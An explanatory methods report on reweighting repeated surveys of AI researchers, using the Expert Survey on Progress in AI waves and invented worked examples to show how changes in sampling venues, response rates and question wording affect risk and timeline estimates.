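# Reweighting surveys of AI researchers when the respondents and their self-descriptions change between waves

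## What repeated surveys of AI researchers measure

In surveys of AI researchers, people who publish AI research answer questions about the technology's future, such as when machines will be able to do everything human workers do and how likely advanced AI is to lead to catastrophe for humanity. Some of these surveys are repeated every few years. Each round is called a wave, and readers tend to interpret the difference between two waves as a change in what experts think.

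A figure for catastrophic risk can also change because the survey team invited different people, different people replied, or the question changed. Reweighting means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample's composition, meaning the shares of different kinds of respondents, matches a chosen one. It can help correct for changes in who was invited or who replied, but not for a change in the question.

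### Four reasons for a change between waves

When answers shift between survey waves, most readers assume that respondents changed their minds, which is often plausible. The largest survey series ran one wave in the summer of 2022 and the next in October 2023. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety came out in between. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that over those fourteen months, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

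The people invited can also change. A survey's target population is the group whose views it sets out to describe, and its sampling frame is the list from which the survey team invites people. AI researchers have no membership register, so the team has to compile a list, usually of people who published at named conferences in one year. For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 1,607 did not work. Anyone who published elsewhere that year, or not at all, had no chance of answering. The list can also become less representative of the population while the conferences stay the same. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the 2024 wave, the survey's authors think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because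 those companies publish less and less at the conferences used.

Most invited researchers don't respond, and if those who do hold different views from those who don't, the results suffer from participation bias. A constant bias would leave trends roughly intact, but the mix of respondents can change between waves. In a hypothetical field, one group puts the risk from AI at 20% on average and everyone else puts it at 5%. If the first group grows from 30% to 50% of respondents between waves, the average rises from 9.5% to 12.5% even though nobody has revised an estimate. Such a shift is harder to detect when the groups are based on self-descriptions that can change, such as how much thought respondents say they have given to AI risk. The same person can then switch groups between waves while staying in the field.

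Answers about AI depend heavily on phrasing. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outdo people at every task and others when machines could take over every occupation. The forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two events seem nearly the same. A team that switched phrasings between waves would find a shift of about seventy years even if no one's opinion had changed. Smaller changes in wording do occur between waves. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues reported a 2019 follow-up to a 2016 survey that replaced "high-level machine intelligence" with a "human-level" version. AI Impacts, the research project behind the original series, notes in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the follow-up changed many other questions too.

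Whether a change in the mix of researchers counts as an error depends on the question. New researchers join the field every year, and if they worry more than established researchers do, the field's average level of worry rises. That rise belongs in an estimate of what today's researchers believe, but it should be removed from an estimate of whether researchers have been persuaded of anything, since it can happen without anyone changing their mind. To reweight the sample, an analyst has to decide which composition it should match, and therefore which of these questions to answer.

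A repeated cross-section draws a fresh sample at each wave, so its results mix individual changes of mind with changes in the sample. A panel questions the same people at several waves, so newcomers cannot explain a change in the results, though people who drop out can still distort them. Zhang and colleagues used some of each design, contacting new authors from the same two conferences that the 2016 survey had used and recontacting people who had answered in 2016.

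### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The main repeated cross-section is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times under the researcher Katja Grace. This report takes its details of the first wave from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), of the second and third from the 2025 paper on both waves, and of the fourth from Portfolio. The first two waves drew on the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS (called NIPS during the first wave) and ICML. The later two added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR.

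| Wave | Fieldwork | Venues and publication year | Number invited | Response rate | Number analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 21% | 352 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 (a random half of the authors) | about 4,300 (calculated from the response rate) | 17% | 738 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | 20,066 | 15% | 2,778 |
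| 2024 | December 2024 | the same six venues, 2023 | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 |

The counts in the last column match those in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but they are not all counts of the same thing. In 2024 the team received 2,052 replies and then removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 it kept everyone who answered at least one question. The 2016 paper gives 352 respondents in its main text and 406 in its comparison of respondents with non-respondents.

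The 15% response rate for 2023 is a share of the 18,459 addresses that worked. As a share of all 20,066 addresses, it is 13.8%, which is more comparable to the 10% for 2024 because that figure matches 2,052 replies from all 19,874 addresses. The response rate has fallen since 2016 on either basis.

To keep the survey short, the team assigns most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2022, 738 people responded, but only 149 answered one question about extinction and 162 answered another. Because the assignment is random, the subsets should not differ systematically from the full group of respondents, but estimates from 149 answers are much noisier than estimates from 738.

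The two papers on the first three waves report their headline results as plain averages and medians, without reweighting. Both check for distortion by comparing subgroups of respondents, and by comparing respondents with non-respondents, on traits such as region and citation count.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace writes that the questions have stayed almost entirely identical across waves, apart from additions and small edits to keep task descriptions accurate. This removes most of the concern about wording for the risk questions, but some concern about context remains, because an old question can draw different answers when new ones come before it. The 2023 wave added questions about a range of possible harms from AI, such as misinformation and inequality, and half of the respondents saw these questions before the survey first mentioned extinction.

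### Two kinds of risk question

ESPAI asks about catastrophe in two ways. The older question, in use since 2016, starts from an assumption. Respondents suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then say how good or bad its overall impact on humanity will be in the long run, by dividing 100% among five outcomes:

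- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example
- good overall
- roughly neutral
- bad overall
- "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)"

The newer question asks directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent gets one of three wordings at random. The general wording asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause this outcome. The second gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, first used in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the general wording.

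The 2023 results, from Grace and colleagues, show how much turns on the choice of question.

| Question in the 2023 wave | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Direct, general wording | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Direct, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Direct, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Respondents who were asked about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI systems gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and so cannot be more probable than the general case. The wordings were assigned at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the result. Naming a mechanism probably raised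 the answers by making the outcome easier to imagine.

The answers to the five-outcome question and the direct question do not belong on one trend line. The five-outcome question assumes HLMI will exist, whereas the direct question leaves respondents to allow for the possibility that it never arrives. Respondents to the five-outcome question must also split 100% among the five outcomes, a constraint the direct question lacks. The two questions cover different outcomes as well. A respondent might consider a permanent worldwide dictatorship "extremely bad" without calling it disempowerment of the species, and a catastrophe caused by AI well short of HLMI fits only the direct question. Grace concedes in the *FAQ* that it isn't clear which outcomes respondents have in mind for either question, and that some mention risks other than extinction in their written comments.

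Splicing answers to different questions into one trend can reverse its direction. On the five-outcome question, the mean answer for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a mean of 16.2% for the general direct wording in 2023. Comparing that figure with the 14% from 2022 would suggest that concern rose by two points, although it fell by five on the question asked in both years. The gap between the two questions in 2023, about seven points, is larger than the change between waves on the five-outcome question. The mistake is especially tempting with the earliest wave, in 2016, when ESPAI had no direct question. Any trend line that starts in 2016 and ends with answers to the direct question must have switched questions.

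Reusing a question in another survey is riskier still. The same 2026 study adapted the general direct wording for the audience of a public event at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5% before the event began. The study attributes the difference from the researchers' 16.2% to a self-selected audience and a different population, an added parenthesis in the question, answer brackets in place of free numbers, and the two years between the surveys. These differences cover all four reasons for a change, and one comparison cannot separate their effects.

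### Median, mean and share above a threshold

Reports of these surveys use three summaries, often without explanation. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so a few very high answers raise it. The third summary is the share of respondents who give at least 10%, which doesn't reflect how far their answers are from 10%.

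Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 80%. The median is 5%, the mean is 17.4%, and four in ten give at least 10%. If the two who said 5% now say 10%, the median doubles and the share giving at least 10% rises to six in ten, but the mean rises by only one percentage point. If instead the researcher who said 80% now says 20%, the mean falls by six percentage points, while the median and the share don't change.

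Real waves show the same pattern. Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability given to "extremely bad" stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents answering at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. A headline could truthfully have reported either no change or a marked fall. On the general direct wording, Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for 2024. The median had doubled in about fourteen months, while the mean had risen by about two percentage points.

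The median is prone to such jumps because 47% of respondents already answered 10% or more in 2023, so another four in every hundred doing so would have been enough to lift it to 10%. A modest change in who replied could do that as easily as respondents changing their minds. The share depends heavily on whether answers of exactly 10% are counted, since people answer in round numbers and many choose that figure. The 2025 paper refers in one place to respondents who gave "greater than" 10% and elsewhere to those who gave at least 10%. Only the second reading fits its other numbers, because if 51% had answered above 10% on the loss-of-control wording, the median there would have been higher than 10%.

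## How reweighting works, with a worked example

This example uses an invented survey series of AI researchers because Grace and colleagues did not reweight ESPAI's headline results. Each of its two waves has 1,000 respondents, some from universities and some from industry. Respondents estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and the reported result is the share who answer at least 10%.

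| | Share of wave 1 | At least 10%, wave 1 | Share of wave 2 | At least 10%, wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 80% | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| Industry | 20% | 30% | 40% | 34% |
| Everyone | 100% | 38% | 100% | 40% |

The overall percentage is the sum of each group's percentage multiplied by its share of respondents. For wave 1 that is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 38, and for wave 2 it is 0.6 × 44 + 0.4 × 34 = 40. The overall percentage rises by only two points, although it rises by four in each group, because industry researchers are less worried than academics in both waves and their share of respondents doubles.

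### Post-stratification

Post-stratification is the simplest way to remove the effect of the changed mix. The analyst sorts respondents into groups that don't overlap, looks up each group's share of a reference population, and gives every member of the group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the reference population ÷ group's share of the sample

If the analyst takes wave 1's composition as the reference, each academic in wave 2 gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33 and each industry researcher gets 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. The 600 academics then count as 800 people and the 400 industry researchers as 200. *Post-Stratification* (Little, 1993) expresses the same weight in counts, as the total number of respondents times the group's population share, divided by the number of respondents in the group.

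To get a weighted mean, the analyst multiplies each answer by its respondent's weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. The share of respondents who answered at least 10% is calculated the same way, with those answers counted as 1 and all others as 0. In wave 2, 264 academics and 136 industry researchers answered at least 10%. After weighting, they count as 352 and 68 people, or 420 out of 1,000 (42%).

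*Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) warns against reading a weight as a fact about a respondent, since weights depend on the whole survey. An industry researcher who gave identical answers in both waves would have a weight of 1 in wave 1 and 0.5 in wave 2, only because more industry researchers replied the second time. But the weights do not depend on anyone's answers, which *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) treats as a key feature of the classical methods. This lets an analyst fix the weights before seeing the results, so the analyst cannot pick the set that gives a preferred trend.

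Groups can combine several traits, such as sector and region, but each added trait multiplies the number of groups. Two sectors, four regions and three career stages make 24. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, advises having at least 50 respondents in each group, because weights based on fewer are noisy and can become very large. One of ESPAI's extinction questions had 149 answers in 2022, not enough for three groups of 50.

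### Choosing the composition to match

Instead of weighting to wave 1's composition, the analyst could weight each wave to its own sampling frame, the list of people invited. If the frame in the invented survey was 80% academic for wave 1 and 70% academic for wave 2, the analyst would weight wave 1's respondents to 80% academic and wave 2's to 70%. The analyst could also weight every wave to a fixed standard population, such as half academics and half industry researchers.

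| Composition to match | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Change | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 40% | +2 | What did the people who replied think? |
| Each wave's own frame | 38% | 41% | +3 | What did the people on each list think? |
| Wave 1's respondents | 38% | 42% | +4 | What would have happened if the mix had stayed the same? |
| Fixed, half and half | 35% | 39% | +4 | How do all the waves compare under one common mix? |

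The wave 2 estimate is 42% with wave 1's mix of sectors, 41% with the mix on wave 2's list, and 40% with the mix among people who replied. The first one-point drop comes from a change in who was invited, and the second from industry researchers replying at a higher rate than academics. If the list tracks the field, the first drop reflects a real change in the field. Weighting to match the list cannot correct for people who are missing from it, whatever their sector.

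Any fixed composition gives a rise of four points here, because both groups rose by four. The choice of composition matters when the groups move by different amounts. If academics instead go from 40% to 48% while industry researchers go from 30% to 28%, the raw total for wave 2 is again 40%. The total rises by six points at wave 1's composition and by four at wave 2's. With a standard population of one academic to nine industry researchers, it falls by one. All three results are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them cannot know that the groups moved in opposite directions, so the group figures need to appear alongside any reweighted total.

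### Splitting a change into two parts

The reweighted figure of 42% makes it possible to divide the raw change between waves. It combines wave 2's answers with wave 1's composition, so it differs from wave 1's 38% only in the answers and from wave 2's 40% only in the composition:

40 − 38 = (42 − 38) + (40 − 42) = 4 − 2

The raw rise of two points is a rise of four within groups and a fall of two from composition.

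Demographers have long split changes in birth and death rates in this way. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, traces the method to a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa. For each group, let c be its share of respondents and r the percentage of its members who give at least 10%, with 1 and 2 marking the waves. The total T for a wave is the sum of c × r over the groups, and Kitagawa's formula is

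T₂ − T₁ = Σ ½(c₁ + c₂)(r₂ − r₁) + Σ ½(r₁ + r₂)(c₂ − c₁)

where Σ means adding up over the groups. The left-hand sum is the change within groups, at the average composition of the two waves. The right-hand sum is the effect of composition, at each group's average answer. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the formula is exact, because the mixed terms c₁r₂ and c₂r₁ cancel and leave c₂r₂ − c₁r₁ for each group. In the invented survey the average composition is 70% academic and 30% industry, so the change within groups is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 4. The groups' average answers are 42% and 32%, so the effect of composition is 42 × (−0.2) + 32 × 0.2 = −2.

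The averages matter because the two parts generally don't add up to the total change when both are measured from wave 1. Das Gupta shows this with the US birth rate, which fell by 3.536 births per 1,000 people between 1940 and 1988. With 1940 as the base for both parts, falling birth rates within age and sex groups account for 2.940 and the changing mix of ages and sexes accounts for 0.620. These add up to 3.560, which is 0.024 more than the actual fall. Kitagawa's averages give 2.928 and 0.608, which add up to exactly 3.536.

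A remainder of 0.024 is harmless, but it can be much larger. In the variant where academics rise by eight points and industry researchers fall by two, measuring from wave 1 gives +6 within groups and −2 from composition, which sum to +4, twice the actual rise. Kitagawa's averages give +5 and −3. Inserting the reweighted total between the two waves, as in the first calculation, gives +6 and −4. Both of these splits sum to the actual rise, and they differ only in how they divide the part of the change that comes from groups' figures and sizes changing at the same time. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* explains that Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which reports this part separately as an interaction. For the averaged version, Das Gupta quotes her argument that "changes in rates and composition are seldom independent", so there is no special reason to use either year as the base.

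A decomposition of two waves can also be fragile, as a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan shows. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk* (2026) found that deaths around birth and in infancy fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Changes within birthweight bands accounted for a fall of 8.01, while a shift in the mix of birthweights added 0.45. Because the smallest bands vary a lot from year to year, the researchers repeated the calculation with several years pooled at each end. The fall was then 5.56, with 4.65 from within the bands and 0.91 from the mix, which now lowered deaths instead of raising them. The researchers also withdrew an earlier statement that about 95% of the improvement came from within the bands. Such percentages make little sense when the two parts have opposite signs. In the invented survey, for example,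 the change within groups would be 200% of the rise.

Even an exact decomposition doesn't show why the groups changed. Das Gupta cautions that the effects it estimates need not be causal. For example, the four-point rise among academics could come from newcomers who were already worried.

### Raking

To post-stratify on sector and region together, an analyst needs the reference share of every combination, such as academics in Asia. Often only the separate totals for sector and region are available, perhaps because they come from different sources. Raking needs only these totals. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the sector totals, then adjusts the new weights to match the region totals. The second adjustment usually upsets the match on sector, so the analyst repeats both steps until the weighted sample matches both sets of totals closely enough.

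Suppose the reference population in the invented survey is 80% academic and 20% industry, and half of it lives in Asia. Wave 2's respondents count as follows at each step.

| Step | Academic, Asia | Academic, elsewhere | Industry, Asia | Industry, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Match sector | 266.7 | 533.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Match region | 363.6 | 421.1 | 136.4 | 78.9 |
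| Match sector again | 370.7 | 429.3 | 126.7 | 73.3 |
| Match region again | 372.7 | 427.0 | 127.3 | 73.0 |

After two cycles, the region totals are exactly 500 each, and the weighted total for academics is 799.7, against a target of 800. Dividing the last row by the first gives the final weights, which range from 0.36 for industry researchers outside Asia to 1.86 for academics in Asia.

Raking matches the totals for each trait but doesn't correct how the traits combine. Among the respondents, there is one academic per industry researcher in Asia and two elsewhere. Raking changes these ratios to about 2.9 and 5.9, so the ratio outside Asia is still twice the ratio in Asia. If that difference reflects who replied rather than the field itself, the combinations remain wrong even though every total matches. The error affects the result when a group's views differ from what its sector and region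 would separately predict, for example if industry researchers in Asia are unusually worried. Little's advice is therefore to rake when the effects of the traits are roughly additive and to merge groups when they aren't.

Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, showed that raking belongs to a larger family of methods. Each method adjusts a set of initial weights to match the known totals while changing the weights as little as possible, and the methods differ in how they measure that change. One of them can produce negative weights. Classical raking keeps all weights positive but sometimes makes a few of them extremely large, and other versions cap the weights at chosen limits. Deville and Särndal proved that in large samples all these methods give nearly the same estimates and the same precision. For a survey with a thousand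 respondents, the choice of traits and reference totals will usually matter more than the choice of method.

### Weighting by the probability of a reply

Post-stratification and raking compare respondents with a reference population, whereas inverse-probability weighting compares them with the people who were invited and didn't reply. The analyst estimates each respondent's probability of replying and uses one divided by that probability as the weight. If one in ten people in a group replied, each respondent from that group stands for ten invited people. The analyst needs data on everyone invited, such as the citation counts and regions that Grace and colleagues used to compare ESPAI's respondents with its non-respondents.

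Suppose the invented survey invited 10,000 people to wave 2: 7,000 academics and 3,000 industry researchers. The 600 academics and 400 industry researchers who replied represent response rates of 8.6% and 13.3%. The inverses of these rates give weights of 11.67 and 7.5. Dividing both by ten gives 1.17 and 0.75, the same weights as post-stratifying to the list, so the estimate is again 41%. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) describes post-stratification in general as weighting by the inverse of each group's response rate.

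The two methods differ once the analyst estimates the probabilities with a regression model instead of group by group. The model can use a trait like citation count directly, whereas post-stratification requires the analyst to divide it into bands. *balance* (2023), which describes a weighting package, notes this limitation of post-stratification. But if the model estimates the probabilities poorly, the weights will be poor too.

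The methods can also be combined, as Kolenikov shows with a made-up survey of university alumni. The university knows how many alumni it has by year and degree, and its invitation list also records gender. Among those invited who took a bachelor's degree in 2007, 480 were men and 520 were women, but only 153 men replied, against 261 women. Post-stratifying by year and degree leaves men at 37% of this group because it doesn't use gender. Weighting by the probability of a reply and then post-stratifying raises them to 44%, much closer to the 48% among those invited. The remaining gap arises partly because Kolenikov's model leaves out combinations of traits. In a survey of AI researchers, the first step would correct for who on the list replied, and the second would match the list to any better information about the field.

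### Weighted medians

ESPAI's risk figures are often medians, which need a different calculation. The analyst sorts the answers from lowest to highest, adds up their weights in that order, and stops at the answer where the running sum passes half the total weight.

In an invented example with wave 2's proportions, six academics answer 1, 3, 10, 10, 10 and 25%, and four industry researchers answer 0, 2, 5 and 5%. The ordinary median is 5%. If each academic has a weight of 1.33 and each industry researcher a weight of 0.5, the weights add up to 10, so the weighted median is the answer at which the running total passes 5. The six lowest answers have a combined weight of 4.67. The next answer is 10% from an academic, which brings the total to 6, so the weighted median is 10%. Reweighting doubles the median but raises the mean only from 7.1% to 8.5%. Medians of round numbers jump under reweighting,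 as they do between waves, because there are few or no answers between the round numbers.

The split between change within groups and change in composition also doesn't work for medians. In this example, the academics' median is 10% and the industry researchers' is 3.5%. Averaging these with weights of 80% and 20% gives 8.7%, but the weighted median is 10%. To reweight a median, the analyst therefore needs the individual answers as well as the group weights. With those, the analyst can still calculate wave 2's median at wave 1's composition and compare it with wave 1's median.

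### The cost in precision

Reweighting usually makes an estimate noisier, because it relies more heavily on some respondents and makes less use of others. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple measure of the loss, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

In the invented survey, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 600 × (4/3)² + 400 × 0.5² = 1,166.7. The effective sample size is the square of the first sum divided by the second, or 1,000,000 ÷ 1,166.7 = 857, so the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 857 unweighted respondents. The raked weights vary more and give an effective sample size of about 795. Kish's measure also equals n ÷ (1 + CV²), where n is the number of respondents and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so it falls as the weights vary more.

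The drop in effective sample size from 1,000 to 857 widens the margin of error by about 8%, which is small compared with the noise already present. If both invented waves were random samples, the rise from 38% to 42% would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so even the corrected rise could be chance. The problem is worse for questions that only some respondents see, because the same weights would reduce 149 answers to an effective 128.

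Kish's formula assumes that the groups have little to do with the answers. *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) showed that weighting can make an estimate more precise when the groups and answers are related. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every academic gave at least 10% and no industry researcher did. The raw total would vary with the number of academics who happened to reply, while the total reweighted to 80% academics would always be 80%. Kish's formula would still give an effective sample size of 857, because it uses only the weights. In the original example, where the groups differ by ten points, calculating the standard error directly gives almost the same result as Kish's formula.

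Little and Vartivarian conclude that weighting on a trait reduces bias only if the trait is related both to who replies and to what they answer. Weighting on a trait related only to who replies adds noise without removing bias, while weighting on one related only to the answers improves precision. They consider the link to the answers more important. In a survey about AI risk, sector is therefore worth weighting on only if academics and industry researchers tend to give different answers.

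### What reweighting assumes

Every method so far assumes that, within each group, the people who reply have the same views on average as those who don't. Little and Vartivarian express the bias that remains after weighting as the sum, over all groups, of each group's population share times the difference between its repliers' average and the whole group's average. Weighting doesn't change these differences, so bias remains wherever people's opinions affect whether they reply. Demographic traits may capture those opinions poorly. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error.

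Weighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose the true population behind wave 2 of the invented survey is 80% academic, and 38% of all academics would give at least 10%, compared with 44% of the academics who replied. In industry, the true figure is 40%, compared with 34% among those who replied. The correct total is 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 40 = 38.4%, so the raw 40% is 1.6 points too high and the reweighted 42% is 3.6 points too high. The overestimate for academics and the underestimate for industry partly cancelled in the raw total, but reweighting gave more influence to the academics, so less of their error was cancelled.

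Estimating a trend at a fixed composition requires only that the gap between repliers and non-repliers in each group stays the same from wave to wave, because a constant bias does not change the trend. Even this is hard to verify when response rates are falling.

Every group also has to appear in every wave the analyst compares. Suppose wave 1 had surveyed only academics, of whom 40% gave at least 10%. Matching wave 2 to wave 1 would give industry researchers a weight of 0 ÷ 0.4 = 0, so the analyst would compare only academics, 40% against 44%. This comparison is valid for academics and uses 600 of wave 2's respondents. Matching wave 1 to wave 2 is impossible, because the weight for industry researchers would be 0.4 ÷ 0. Deville and Särndal note that the post-stratified estimate is undefined when a group has no respondents.

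No formula can supply the missing answers from industry researchers in wave 1. At wave 2's composition, wave 1's total would have been 24% if none of them gave at least 10% and 64% if all of them did. Wave 2's total of 40% could therefore be anything from a rise of 16 points to a fall of 24. An analyst can narrow this range only by assuming something about industry researchers in wave 1, for instance that they were ten points below academics, as they were in wave 2. Merging the groups avoids the division by zero, but it assumes that industry researchers would have answered like academics. Raking still works when a combination is empty, such as industry researchers from Asia, as long as some industry researchers and some people from Asia replied. It can't match the total for a sector with no respondents.

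Finally, the survey has to measure the groups in the same way each time. Suppose the same 1,000 people answer both waves of the invented survey and nobody changes their mind, so the raw total correctly stays at 38%. Wave 1 asks for respondents' main employer, and 80% are academics. Wave 2 asks whether they do any work for a company, so 200 academics with part-time company jobs now count as industry researchers, and 140 of them give at least 10%. The share giving at least 10% falls from 40% to 30% among academics and rises from 30% to 50% among industry researchers. Reweighting wave 2 to 80% academics then gives 34%, a false fall of four points. The same error can occur even if the question stays the same, when respondents revise how they describe themselves, as voters do with their party identification.

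## From two publication venues to six, 2022 to 2023

Between the 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI, the mean probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell by five points, and the date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved thirteen years earlier. The survey team also invited nearly five times as many people in 2023 and drew them from six publication venues instead of two. It offered respondents $50 that year, and a much larger share of them finished the survey. Any of these changes could have shifted the results even if no researcher had changed their mind.

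### Who the new venues added

In 2022, AI Impacts invited only half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors because it had split the list at random with another survey team. In 2023 it did not split the list, and it added four venues. Inviting a random half makes the sample smaller without favoring any kind of researcher, but adding venues can change the mix of researchers.

NeurIPS and ICML are machine-learning conferences. ICLR, which concentrates on deep learning, and the journal JMLR mostly add similar researchers. AAAI and IJCAI cover AI as a whole, including planning, logical reasoning and multi-agent systems, so they add some people who do little machine learning.

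The groups overlap because many researchers publish at several venues. According to Grace and colleagues, 3,270 people opened the 2023 survey. Of these, 1,895 (58%) had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2022, including 529 who had also published at one of the added venues. The other 1,375 (42%) had published only at the added venues, so the team would not have invited them if it had kept to the original two conferences.

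These counts include 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. Grace and colleagues don't break those 492 down by venue, so the share of NeurIPS and ICML authors among the 2,778 actual respondents could be anywhere from 51% to 68%. The illustrative calculations below use 58%.

### Comparing the old and new venues

Grace and colleagues checked the effect of the added venues by comparing subgroups, without reweighting. They concluded that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had "very similar opinions to the full sample".

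Looking only at the NeurIPS and ICML authors is a simple form of reweighting. If the reference population consists entirely of such authors, post-stratification gives each of them a weight of 0.58⁻¹ = 1.72 and everyone else a weight of 0 ÷ 0.42 = 0. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change a weighted average, so these weights give the same result as weights of 1 and 0. Dropping the other 42% of the answers widens the margin of error by about 31%.

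Restricting the sample this way doesn't fully recreate the 2022 list. Someone who published at NeurIPS in 2021 and only at ICLR in 2022 could have received an invitation to the 2022 wave, but would have a weight of zero in 2023. The restriction also doesn't correct for changes in which invitees replied.

Comparing a subgroup with the full sample understates how much it differs from the other respondents, because the full sample includes the subgroup. Suppose 50% of NeurIPS and ICML authors gave a certain answer and 40% of the others did. The full-sample figure would be 45.8%, only 4.2 points below the subgroup's, although the two groups differ by ten points. In their paper's discussion, Grace and colleagues describe their check as a comparison of the subgroup with the full sample, but the title of the supporting table refers to the original conferences and the new ones.

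The table gives the difference, in years, between the dates at which each milestone reaches a 50% chance of being feasible. It includes all 38 rows, sorted, with the values rounded.

| Milestone | Years | Milestone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | −6.30 | Prove publishable theorems | 0.07 |
| All Atari games | −4.50 | Explain moves in games | 0.07 |
| Telephone banking | −1.34 | Learn to sort long lists | 0.09 |
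| Video from a new angle | −0.47 | Open-ended factual questions | 0.10 |
| Recognise object seen once | −0.43 | Atari after 20 minutes' play | 0.13 |
| Simple Python code | −0.40 | Group new objects into classes | 0.14 |
| Find laws of a virtual world | −0.28 | Questions with no settled answer | 0.15 |
| Go with human-level practice | −0.26 | Surgeon | 0.17 |
| HLMI (all tasks) | −0.25 | Translate speech using subtitles | 0.19 |
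| StarCraft from screen video | −0.11 | Truck driver | 0.20 |
| 5 km race by a robot | −0.09 | Assemble LEGO | 0.22 |
| Simple factual questions | −0.08 | Random new computer game | 0.38 |
| Fake Taylor Swift song | −0.07 | Bestselling fiction | 0.39 |
| Read text aloud | −0.06 | AI researcher | 0.41 |
| Translate a new language | −0.04 | Top 40 song | 0.45 |
| Retail salesperson | −0.03 | Translate text | 0.50 |
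| Transcribe speech | 0.04 | Angry Birds | 0.50 |
| Putnam mathematics contest | 0.05 | World Series of Poker | 0.52 |
| Fold laundry | 0.06 | School history essay | 0.56 |

Every row in the table concerns a date. None covers the five-outcome question or the extinction questions, so the table supports the claim of similar opinions only for timelines.

Grace and colleagues don't say which group they subtracted from which, so the signs don't show who expects earlier dates. All but three of the differences are under 0.6 years, which is closer agreement than sampling noise would normally allow. On publishable theorems, for instance, the groups differ by less than a month, but the margin of error for the change between the 2022 and 2023 answers on that milestone was about seven years either way. The smaller 2022 sample accounts for part of that margin, but a gap of under a month would still be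 somewhat unlikely. The paper gives no standard errors for the venue differences, so the differences would be worth recalculating from the raw answers.

### The shift in timelines

Grace and colleagues report these forecasts for the three waves, with different respondents answering about tasks and about occupations.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
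| All tasks (HLMI), 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The added venues explain almost none of the change in the HLMI date. On the least favourable reading of the venue table, the 2023 date for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone differs from the date for all respondents by three months, compared with a change of thirteen years between waves. For occupations, the venue difference of 6.3 years could account for up to 13% of the 48-year change. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both waves, the venue differences average 0.11 years, while the average shift between waves is one year. The added venues are harder to rule out as an explanation for individual tasks such as telephone banking, where the difference between venues is about as large as the difference between waves.

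The HLMI shift is also unlikely to be sampling noise. Grace and colleagues tested it on the half of respondents who gave the number of years until HLMI reached a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. After dropping the most extreme answers at both ends, they found a difference in averages of 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4.

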